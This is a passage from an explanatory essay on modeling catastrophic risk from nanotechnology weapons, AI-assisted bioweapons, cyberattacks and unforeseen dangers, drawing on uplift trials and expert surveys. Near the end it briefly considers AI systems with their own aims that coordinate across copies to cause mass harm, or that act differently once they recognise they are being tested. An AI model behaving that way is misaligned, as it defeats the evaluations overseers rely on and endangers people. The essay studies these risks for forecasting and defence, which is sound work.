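| Input | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intent of terrorists and individuals | Mostly | A wish for mass death rarely depends on one kind of weapon |
| Intent of states | Partly | Past weapons programs are relevant, but states care whether they can control a weapon |
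| Number of capable actors | No | Nobody has the technology, and nobody knows who would control it |
| Steps and cost | No | No production process exists |
| Success | Partly | Police would still catch plotters, but the rate of technical failure is unknown |
| Severity | No | There have been no attacks |

State intent needs the most care. A drone or missile made with APM would not spread back to the attacker's own people as a contagious pathogen could, so governments might be more willing to use it. Nuclear and conventional weapons are probably a better reference class for APM weapons than biological weapons are.

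Sotos's method of counting scientific authors would not work for estimating the number of capable actors. Several dozen people wrote the two CBN papers, and none of them can make a weapon with the technique. Eventually, the capable actors could be one government or, if unrestricted factories became household goods, billions of people. The survival formula works for any of these values but doesn't help choose among them.

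The severity of attacks with APM is just as uncertain. If they followed the same power law as past chemical and biological attacks, about one in 10,000 would kill more than 100 million people. If they followed the power law for terrorism in general, about one in 3.6 billion of the attacks that killed at least 12 people would kill more than 100 million. Neither reference class includes attacks that used self-replicating factories.

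### The chance that the weapon comes to exist

The ten-specialist scenario fills most of these gaps with assumptions. If ten chemists or engineers replace the ten biologists, and about as many organizations have the right skills, the average rate stays at 0.28% a year. To get an actual risk, a forecaster has to multiply this rate by the chance that APM arrives and the chance that it makes a weapon this cheap and easy to build.

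Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, guessed in 2022 that advanced nanotechnology had a 4% to 5% chance of arriving by 2040, but stressed that the guess was unstable. Snodin's essay *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* puts the chance at 1% to 2% without transformative AI. The table combines these guesses with two invented views at the extremes. The numbers in the third column are also invented.

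| View | Chance that APM arrives by 2040 | Chance that it makes the weapon this easy | Annual rate in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about the technology | 50% | 50% | 1 in 1,400 |
| Snodin | 4.5% | 10% | 1 in 79,000 |
| Snodin, without transformative AI | 1.5% | 10% | 1 in 240,000 |
| Skeptic | 0.01% | 1% | 1 in 360 million |

The highest rate is 250,000 times the lowest, even though all four forecasters agree about what would happen if the weapon existed. By comparison, the 90% interval for the rate given that the weapon exists spans a factor of about 1,900. The intent rate would again be the largest source of uncertainty if everyone accepted Snodin's guesses, but real opinions are further apart than that. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous form of APM might be possible within a decade, given enough money and agreement on how to proceed, while the other three specialists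 Open Philanthropy interviewed thought it was further away.

People have known about the idea of atomically precise manufacturing for 40 years without achieving it. Given that record, a Jeffreys prior gives a 14% chance of success by 2040, but it would give the same answer for any machine that people had failed to build for 40 years, even a physically impossible one. Snodin put the chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible even in principle at 20% to 70%, so there may well be no risk to estimate.

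Sotos avoided the problem by setting nanotechnology aside. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* argues that nanotechnology lacks biotechnology's "universal desirability". Any species that evolved would suffer from genetic disease and want to cure it, but could do without nanotechnology. This is a reasonable way to choose a technology for a theory of why the galaxy looks empty, because such a theory needs a danger that almost no civilization avoids.

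Nobody can estimate how many capable actors there would be, which is a good reason to leave APM out of a forecast for Earth. The possibility that some species would not want the technology is a poor reason, because only one well-funded developer has to want it, and cheaper goods, energy and medicine are strong incentives. Sotos's introduction also lists nanotechnology beside biotechnology as a possible source of self-replicating elements that could spread worldwide at low cost.

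Forecasters may get some warning. The specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed thought close observers were extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities, unless a government developed them in secret. A forecaster could therefore start with a low probability and raise it if, for example, researchers ran thousands of tools in parallel at room temperature. Automated research would shorten the time between such a milestone and a dangerous system.

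### If states get it first

Large organizations are more likely than terrorists to build the first APM system. CBN depends partly on public money. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* says that AI could help people invent APM "far sooner", and that large companies and governments are more likely than terrorists to control AI systems capable of creating new weapons. A terrorist group might still steal a factory or buy one later.

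A model built on terrorism data would then be wrong about the early years, because its intent rate would be based on people who want mass death, and governments have other reasons to use a powerful weapon. Phoenix warned of an arms race, and of one country using force to stop another from getting advanced APM. A country that could multiply its factories in days might gain a decisive lead, so its rivals would have a reason to attack before it gained that lead.

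Nuclear weapons provide a rough base rate for states. Countries have held them for a little over 500 state-years without killing 100 million people, which gives a Jeffreys estimate of about 0.1% per state per year. If five states had APM weapons for 20 years, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 10%. Terrorism data would put the risk over the same period near zero. The nuclear rate could be too low, because it comes from a period when each side expected the other to be able to retaliate.

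Suppose factories then spread to ten million owners, each with a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Together, the owners would add an annual risk of 1%, twice that from the five states. Terrorism data would then become useful. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates for the two periods, and a guess about when the first ends.

### What experts guessed in 2008

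Without data, forecasters have often relied on expert estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The 2% estimate for extinction by an engineered pandemic comes from this survey. The table shows the median answers.

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
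|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

Participants thought nanotechnology weapons and engineered pandemics were equally likely to kill a billion people, but that the weapons were 2.5 times as likely to cause extinction. The difference is in severity, the input for which APM has no data. Participants also thought nanotechnology weapons were only 2.5 times less likely to kill a billion people than a million. Under the power law for past chemical and biological attacks, a billion deaths would be about 32 times less likely than a million.

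Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised readers to treat its results with caution. Their results for each question excluded participants who skipped it, some of whom may have meant zero. If a third of the participants had skipped the question on nanotechnology weapons because they meant zero, the correct median would be the lower quartile of the answers counted.

The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Reason's *The End of Humanity*, a report from the event, describes a series of presentations on how billions of people could die. Vivid examples make such events seem more likely, and Sandberg and Bostrom listed this bias among their concerns. It would affect every row of the table, but participants could check their pandemic estimates against real outbreaks, while for nanotechnology weapons they had only arguments about a machine that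 nobody had built.

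## Applying the models to AI

Unlike atomically precise manufacturing, AI already exists, so a modeler can count its users and learn from experiments. A model of misuse can treat AI as a tool for building other weapons, as the weapon itself, as in a cyberattack, or as an agent acting on its own aims. The table shows how each role changes the four links in the chain.

| Link | AI helps people build weapons | AI carries out cyberattacks | AI acts on its own aims |
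|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | More, because less skilled people can complete the steps | More, and each can attack more often | AI systems join the count |
| Intent | May rise if success looks likelier | Still human, and partly visible in past attacks | Human rates do not apply |
| Success | Rises | Rises unless defenders gain as much | Unknown |
| Severity | Rises if AI makes the weapon deadlier | Depends on what the attacked computers control | Depends on what the system can reach |

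### From a test result to an annual risk

*Uplift is* how much using an AI system increases an actor's chance of success. AI companies test for uplift, but their tests don't measure how much more likely an attack becomes. Righetti, a researcher at the institute GovAI, built a model that uses test results to estimate this for one kind of attack. In this attack, one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least capable actors today, so AI could make the most difference to them.

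The model multiplies six parameters:

A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year

- A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also succeed outside it, where they would have to obtain materials and avoid the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year, which means putting in at least a month of work.
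- E is the chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people.
- D is the number of deaths if it does.

The summary tables in Righetti's report mistakenly describe O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The section that estimates O uses it to mean the share who succeed, and the published results make sense only with that definition.

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI passed two thresholds. The first is an AI "lab coach" that would raise by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus within three months, as measured in a randomized trial. The second is an AI "ops coach" that would help these graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges would score at seven out of nine on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

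The next table gives Righetti's point estimates for three groups of people. Arrows mark the values that change if AI passes both thresholds.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
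| R: would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful releases per year (A × L × O × R) | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

The three groups together produce 0.0081 successful releases a year without the AI and 0.057 with it. E is 20% in both cases, so the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's published figures are 0.15% and 1.05%. They come from simulations over the whole range of each input. If O were the share of attackers who are stopped, the annual chance with the AI would be 2.7%.

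With the AI, the share of the risk from biology PhDs falls from 74% to 21%, while the share from science and engineering graduates rises from 19% to 60%. Sandberg and Nelson's model predicts this shift from strong actors to weak ones when steps become easier.

Nearly half of the increase comes from assuming greater intent. Righetti doubles R for the two groups without biology PhDs, because more people might try if they expected to succeed. Without that change, the risk would reach only 0.69%. One reviewer considered raising R but decided it was too speculative. The ops coach has no direct effect on the result because Righetti leaves O unchanged, assuming that better planning would roughly cancel out the lower natural ability of the people AI newly enabled to make a virus.

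### How uncertain is the estimate?

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, made their own estimates with the same model. The experts included Kathleen Vogel and Gary Ackerman, who have both studied groups that might seek such weapons. The table gives each estimate with its 90% range, and shows the median answer for these reviewers.

| Source | Annual chance of an epidemic today | If AI passes both thresholds |
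|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

Since the experts' median was 0.2% and the median of all 11 reviewers was 0.1%, the superforecasters' median must have been about 0.1% or lower. The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates. A larger survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters is better evidence because its participants had not seen those estimates. On similar questions, their medians rose from about 0.3% to about 2%, though Righetti suspects these figures include laboratory accidents. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For several inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

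The average risk is higher than these middle values, as it was for the black-box scenarios. If Righetti's ranges follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average risk is a little under 0.4% without the AI and about 3% with it.

In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000), a difference Righetti values at about $100 billion a year. But an epidemic has to kill only 10,000 people to count in this model, while threat-agnostic models define a catastrophe as 100 million deaths. Righetti's 90% range for deaths per epidemic (D) is 100,000 to 10 million. If D follows a lognormal distribution, about one epidemic in 2,000 would kill more than 100 million people, and the annual chance of a catastrophe would rise from about 1 in 1.3 million to 1 in 190,000.

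Righetti also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps discover a virus that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Passing it raises the annual chance of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but it raises the top of the range for deaths from 10 million to 100 million. One epidemic in 20 would then be a catastrophe, so the annual chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,500, more than 100 times higher than with the two coaches alone. The exact ratio depends on the shape of the curve, but funders who care about catastrophes still have much more reason to worry about AI that designs deadlier viruses than the small rise in the chance of an epidemic suggests.

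### Which of the six inputs would serve for another weapon?

R is the easiest to reuse, because Righetti estimated it partly from other kinds of violence. One comparison is with plots to assassinate American presidents. There have been about 32 of these in 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million people per year.

Part of O would also carry over, because anyone building a weapon has to avoid the police, although the screening of DNA orders matters only for biology. Righetti's evidence includes a database in which 263 of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded, and a study of 23 elaborate heists, of which five failed.

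L is based on an estimate of perseverance that would apply to almost any difficult project. Of the people willing to spend a month on an attack, Righetti expects 32% to continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Most novices would therefore give up before they had learned enough to succeed. Their overall success rate would not rise much unless AI helped people who would otherwise quit within three to six months.

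The rest of L is specific to biology, as are E and D. Righetti's model is therefore a hybrid. Its estimates of intent and persistence are threat-agnostic, but its estimates of technical success and severity come from a threat assessment. Secrecy is also a problem, as it usually is, because the 20% for E draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and Righetti left out some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker.

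### Does AI help novices in practice?

Early evidence that chatbots help people plan biological attacks was weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four studies of the question. One concluded that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Of the three that had one, RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, found no statistically significant uplift, while Anthropic's reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues also objected that getting information is only an early step in an attack, and called for research on all the steps. Righetti's model responds to that objection, but it needs a value for L, which a planning exercise cannot provide.

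The early laboratory trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares human trials since 2023, lists one with eight participants and another with ten. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the first large trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

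Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about minus ten to plus seven percentage points, so AI from mid-2025 probably fell short of Righetti's ten-point threshold. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The AI group made somewhat more progress, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pools the tasks estimates that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. Applying 1.32 to everyone without a biology PhD in Righetti's model raises the annual risk from 0.16% to 0.18%, and even the top of the range, 2.35, raises it only to 0.22%, because most of the risk without AI comes from people with PhDs.

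The comparison group's result may matter more. Righetti assumed that 1% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus without AI, but 6.6% of the novices in this group completed the core tasks. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and most participants attended until the end, while Righetti's 1% allows for people who give up. But the result is a reason to check whether the 1% estimate is too low.

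AI helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both trials, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. If so, AI makes some steps in the chain much easier and leaves others almost as hard as before.

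However, some of the difficulty in the laboratory came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that they mainly lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded.

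If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, successes would have doubled to about 25. This estimate is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite poor advice may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models but weaker evidence about current ones.

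Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on novices' inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They drew on their team's experience rather than a trial, and 144 of the 153 novices failed to complete the core tasks. But stopping 94% of people is weak protection if 20 million might try, and most of the safety in Righetti's model comes from how few people want to try.

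Newer tests have not settled the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using either Reflection's Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but said the trial's results were not statistically significant and included a significant outlier. A trial that small can't show that uplift is absent. It also involved no laboratory work, so it measured the kind of information access that Peppin and colleagues had called insufficient. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has worked in biodefense, examines this gap between what tests measure and real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

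### Shared safeguards and open weights

Sotos's survival formula assumes that actors are independent, but everyone who uses the same AI system faces the same safeguards. One company can therefore guard against misuse by all its customers. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, the company blocked them even though no legal rules required it to.

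A single failure in shared safeguards can also help every attacker. Suppose 100 people a year would carry out an attack if an AI system helped them, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past its safeguards. On average, one person a year gets help. The chance that at least one does is 63%, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in 13 million. Suppose instead that the safeguards stop everyone unless somebody discovers a flaw that lets all 100 people through, and that the chance of this happening is 1% each year. The average is still one person a year, but each year there is a 99% chance that nobody gets help and a 1% chance that all 100 people do.

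Which pattern is worse depends on the weapon. If a single attack could end civilization, shared safeguards are much better, because most years have no attacks. If each attack is survivable but 100 at once would overwhelm hospitals and vaccine makers, shared safeguards could be worse. They also make the historical record less informative. There is an 82% chance of seeing no flaw in 20 years, so we can learn little from a long quiet period about how bad a year with a flaw would be.

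Attackers can also choose among developers, so they need only one system with a serious flaw. If five companies offer equally capable systems and each system has an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one is open to misuse is 4.9%.

Once a developer releases an AI model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and try to remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor them or take the model back. In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make and use a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000 when AI passes both thresholds. If the first AI to do so had open weights, that increase could happen almost overnight. Developers could reduce the danger by removing hazardous material from the training data, one of several protections Righetti mentions.

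Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so the regime change it causes lasts much longer than one caused by a repairable flaw. Passing the two thresholds adds about 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk. A flaw that a company repaired after a month would add less than 0.1 points in total. Weights that remained useful to attackers for 20 years would add a cumulative risk of about 16% if defenses did not improve.

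Developers often reply that someone else would soon have released a similar model. If an equally capable model would have appeared six months later, the first release adds only about half a percentage point to the risk. Reflection compared Beam with an existing model to assess this *marginal risk*. The comparison is reasonable for a single decision, but a series of such decisions can add up to a large change. If ten successive releases each raised attackers' chance of success by 10%, that chance would end up 2.6 times as high, and a small trial of each release would probably not detect the increase.

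### Do frequent cyberattacks give better base rates?

Analysts have data on many more cyberattacks than biological attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to turn such data into a risk estimate. The inputs include how many attacks each attacker attempts per year, the chance that each tactic in an attack works, and the damage a successful attack causes. Analysts first estimate these inputs for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how the inputs would change if an AI system reached a given score on a test, and a simulation combines their answers into a range for the total risk.

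*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) builds models of this kind for a set of attack scenarios, using AI's performance on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. It treats AI's effects on the efficacy, volume and targets of attacks separately. Volume matters more here than in biology because software can easily repeat an attack thousands of times. If AI doubled both the number of attacks and the share that worked, the number of successful attacks would quadruple. The paper also uses language models to estimate some inputs and compares their estimates with people's. This makes the risk model easier to update, but estimates from one language model may all share the same error. Both methods begin with specific scenarios, so they are closer to threat assessment than to Binder and Snyder-Beattie's approach.

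Base rates are more reliable for ordinary attacks because these happen often. If analysts recorded 1,000 serious attacks in a year, chance would make the rate uncertain by only about 3%. If AI then doubled the rate, analysts could see the change within a month, when they recorded about 167 attacks instead of 83. If an event happens once in 50 years, nobody could confirm within a lifetime that its rate had doubled.

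A large sample also gives a more precise slope for a power law. The standard error of the slope is roughly k/√n, where k is the slope and n is the number of events, so 1,000 attacks with a slope of 1 give an error of 0.03. In a forecast for attacks a million times larger, an error of 0.03 changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. The error of 0.2 in the slope for chemical and biological attacks would change the estimate by a factor of 16.

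Precise counts of small cyberattacks help estimate the risk of catastrophic ones only if both come from the same process. A criminal seeking a ransom needs a victim who can pay, while someone trying to kill millions of people by disabling power or water systems has a different motive and has to complete different steps. No cyberattack has killed anywhere near 100 million people, so even a perfect count of thefts and ransoms would leave the intent rate and the severity of a catastrophic attack almost unknown. Many victims also keep attacks secret, and counts from before capable AI may no longer apply.

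Small cyberattacks may be more useful for measuring uplift. If AI helps unskilled people complete harder attacks, their success rate should rise within months, and analysts could use that rate to check forecasts based on test scores. Analysts have no safe equivalent in biology outside a controlled trial.

### AI with aims of its own

Every intent rate so far describes people. Fear of punishment, attachment to others and revulsion at killing stop nearly everyone from attempting mass murder, and nobody knows what would do the same for an AI system. A system might also cause mass death while pursuing some other goal, if people stood in the way. Terrorist manifestos and police records can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

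It is unclear whether to count each copy of an AI model as a separate actor. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that a widely used model has aims that would lead it to attack, and a million copies of it are running. Because the copies come from the same training, if one has dangerous aims, the others probably do too, so the chance of an attack stays near 5% however many copies there are. If each copy instead had an independent 5% chance, an attack would be almost certain. The number of copies does affect whether an attack would succeed. A million copies working together would be more like a large state program than a million lone attackers, and they might avoid the disagreements and leaks that weaken human groups.

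Sotos adds a superintelligent machine to the human actors in the survival formula. In the example with a 39-year median, a machine with the same probability as one person would shorten survival by about two hours, but a machine with a 1% chance per year of ending civilization would cut the median to 25 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the machine's probability, which can't be estimated from data about people. Adding the risks also assumes that the machine doesn't change anyone else's probability, but it might recruit people or give them weapons.

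Snyder-Beattie attributes 80% of the biological risk to terrorists and other non-state actors, in an estimate that excludes AI systems acting on their own. If those systems added as much risk as non-state actors do, the total would rise by 80%, and the non-state share would fall to 44%. To estimate the added risk, a forecaster would need evidence of how AI systems behave. Tests can provide some, but the rate of a behavior in one model may not hold for its successor, and a system that recognizes a test may act differently outside it.

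## What the models can and cannot say about unforeseen scenarios

Binder and Snyder-Beattie were excited about threat-agnostic models partly because the models should apply to scenarios nobody has foreseen. One way to test this is to imagine building such a model just before a past surprise. The September 11 attacks are a fairly easy case, since earlier attacks already implied a reasonable chance of one that large, but nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria are harder cases.

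### Nuclear weapons, seen from 1933

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the same month. Nobody knew which element could sustain one until after chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. 80,000 Hours points out that the weapon went from theory to use in only 12 years.

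A forecaster who studied earlier explosives would have had no warning of how powerful nuclear weapons would be. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, and by 1960 it was 5 million times. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* calculates that the 1945 jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, which works out to one doubling about every 600 years. Other ways of fitting the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

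The formulas for events that have never happened would not have helped either. The record of explosives begins with gunpowder in about the ninth century and contains no comparable jump before 1933. With a Jeffreys prior, 1,100 years without a jump gives a rate of about 0.04% a year, or a 0.5% chance over the 12 years after 1933.

Even in 1945, some records would barely have shown the arrival of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 2014 dollars, not counting the rest of the bomb, while the first nuclear bombs cost $16,800 for the same explosive energy, or $111,000 including development. A forecaster who tracked explosive power per dollar would have seen no improvement. The bombs did not stand out in the death toll either, since the 100,000 to 200,000 people they killed were well under 1% of the war's dead.

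The record was a much better guide to whether states would *seek* such a weapon. Great powers had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War. A forecaster asked in 1933 which countries would want a bomb that could destroy a city could reasonably have named most of the great powers. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all started work on such a bomb within about five years of the discovery of fission.

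An actor willing to seek a weapon may not be willing to use it. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's counts imply that states with biological weapons programs used the weapons in about 6% of the years they had those programs. That rate would predict about 30 uses of nuclear weapons over the roughly 500 state-years in which countries have had them, but they have been used only twice, three days apart. The comparison is rough because many of the biological cases were small or covert, but it shows that an intent rate estimated for one weapon can be far too high for another.

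A forecaster using a black-box scenario in 1933 could therefore have made a good estimate of how many governments would want an atomic bomb, but could not have learned from it that the bomb was coming. Multiplying that demand by a 0.5% chance that the weapon would exist would have given an estimate of almost no risk.

### Mirror bacteria and people who mean well

Mirror bacteria would have left-handed DNA and right-handed amino acids, the reverse of all known life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognize such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. The team could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

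The 38 scientists who issued this warning included some who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group was skeptical at first. According to Zimmer (2024), they spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence that would prove the idea wrong. The evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper said they had all done their best "to shoot it down" and had failed.

Some scientists had foreseen the danger of mirror life, but it was neglected. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), a group of scientists warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes) reports that Open Philanthropy began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt that covered mirror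 life that same year, after someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking into the risk.

A model of malicious intent would have left out this danger because none of the scientists wanted to hurt anyone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten laboratories each had 20 people working with mirror bacteria, and a release had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one person in 500,000 would deliberately release the bacteria in a given year, the annual risk of a catastrophe from malice would be 0.004%. If each laboratory also had a 0.2% chance of an accidental release every year, the annual risk from accidents would be 0.2%, or 50 times as high. Good intentions would also have increased the number of laboratories, because scientists can openly apply for grants to build something they think is useful.

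Binder and Snyder-Beattie wanted accidents included, and one could have estimated the 0.2% from past laboratory leaks. But those leaks involved pathogens already known to be dangerous. In 2019, nobody estimating the risk of accidents would have had reason to count the mirror-cell project, or to give a leak from it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Scientists recognized the danger of mirror bacteria through threat assessment, the method that Binder and Snyder-Beattie advised against. Immunologists, ecologists and plant biologists examined this one threat in detail and published a 299-page technical report. In this case publication probably did more good than harm, because most of the people able to make progress were well-meaning and would stop if warned. Kate Adamala and other researchers abandoned their work on mirror cells, and Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* says that, to its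 authors' knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has halted.

Researchers sometimes propose exploring a danger in the laboratory and publishing the results so that other scientists will avoid it. Snyder-Beattie thinks this is usually a bad trade, because well-intentioned scientists are unlikely to create a doomsday weapon by accident, while a malicious reader could learn from the results. Snyder-Beattie regards mirror bacteria as a rare exception, but still attributes about 5% of the risk to accidents by well-intentioned scientists, partly because mirror bacteria show that other dangers of this kind could exist.

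Some scientists doubt that mirror bacteria are so dangerous. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington, who expects them to be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature. Ireland reports that simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against them, but that the evidence they could evade immune systems is less certain. Counting past attacks and accidents could not help settle this, but laboratory tests could, without anyone making a mirror organism.

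### Which surprises the models cover

Threat-agnostic models work best when the weapon is new but its users are of a familiar kind. The table compares this case with three other kinds of surprise.

| Kind of surprise | Example | What past data can provide |
|---|---|---|
| A new weapon in familiar hands | A state acquires a new kind of bomb | Demand for the weapon, and a rough rate of use |
| A new kind of actor | An AI system with its own aims | Very little about intent |
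| Harm without a perpetrator | A useful organism turns out to be lethal | Rates of accidents, but not which projects to count |
| Several technologies acting together | A cyberattack during a pandemic | A rate for each event, but not their combined effect |

The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar actors is not always clear. The idealists who worry Kaufman may exist today, but they do not appear in the record of attacks, so they are almost as unfamiliar to a modeler as an AI system.

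Harm without a perpetrator can also come from experiments that nobody has run before. 80,000 Hours gives two examples from physics. In 1942, researchers considered whether the first nuclear test could ignite the Earth's atmosphere. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, a group studied whether its collisions could produce black holes or exotic particles that would threaten the planet, and found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Both groups had to rely on physical theory because there were no similar experiments to compare with. Other harms are too gradual to look like an event. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions hormone-disrupting chemicals, which researchers have linked to falling fertility, though he thinks it would be premature to treat them as an extinction threat.

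Models can miss catastrophes caused by combinations of events because they usually estimate the severity of each event separately. Suppose a pandemic would kill 60 million people and a long failure of the power grid would kill 30 million. Neither reaches the threshold for a catastrophe. But if the grid failed during the pandemic, when many repair workers were sick, the failure might kill 60 million instead of 30 million, bringing the total to 120 million. A model that checked each event against the threshold would count no catastrophes. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks combinations may be the most plausible way for a pathogen to contribute to human extinction. He also thinks nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats.

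The same problem affects one of the best threat-agnostic estimates, which concerns natural disasters. Snyder-Beattie and others calculated in 2019 that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, given how long the genus *Homo* has survived. If the genus is two million years old, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting this long at that rate. The estimate covers every natural danger, including those nobody has thought of. But as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, the risk researcher Seth Baum cautions that it leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization. Early humans did not depend on power grids, so their survival is little evidence of how people would fare in a disaster that destroys one.

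Any estimate of the risk from unforeseen dangers is a guess. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks at 1 in 30 over about a century, or 0.03% a year, the same probability he gave engineered pandemics. If these estimates are right, a model that left out every unforeseen danger would miss as much risk as one that left out engineered pandemics.

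### Listing routes of harm instead of weapons

Snyder-Beattie now also uses another approach that doesn't assume a particular weapon. It lists the ways any biological threat could reach its victims, rather than estimating how often people will attack.

*The four pillars*, a 2025 essay on biological defense, explains why Snyder-Beattie does not start with a list of pathogens. Ranking viruses and bacteria by danger and developing a treatment for each is a good way to prepare for natural diseases, but a determined attacker can alter a pathogen on the list or choose one that isn't on it. Mirror bacteria, for example, probably would not have been on such a list.

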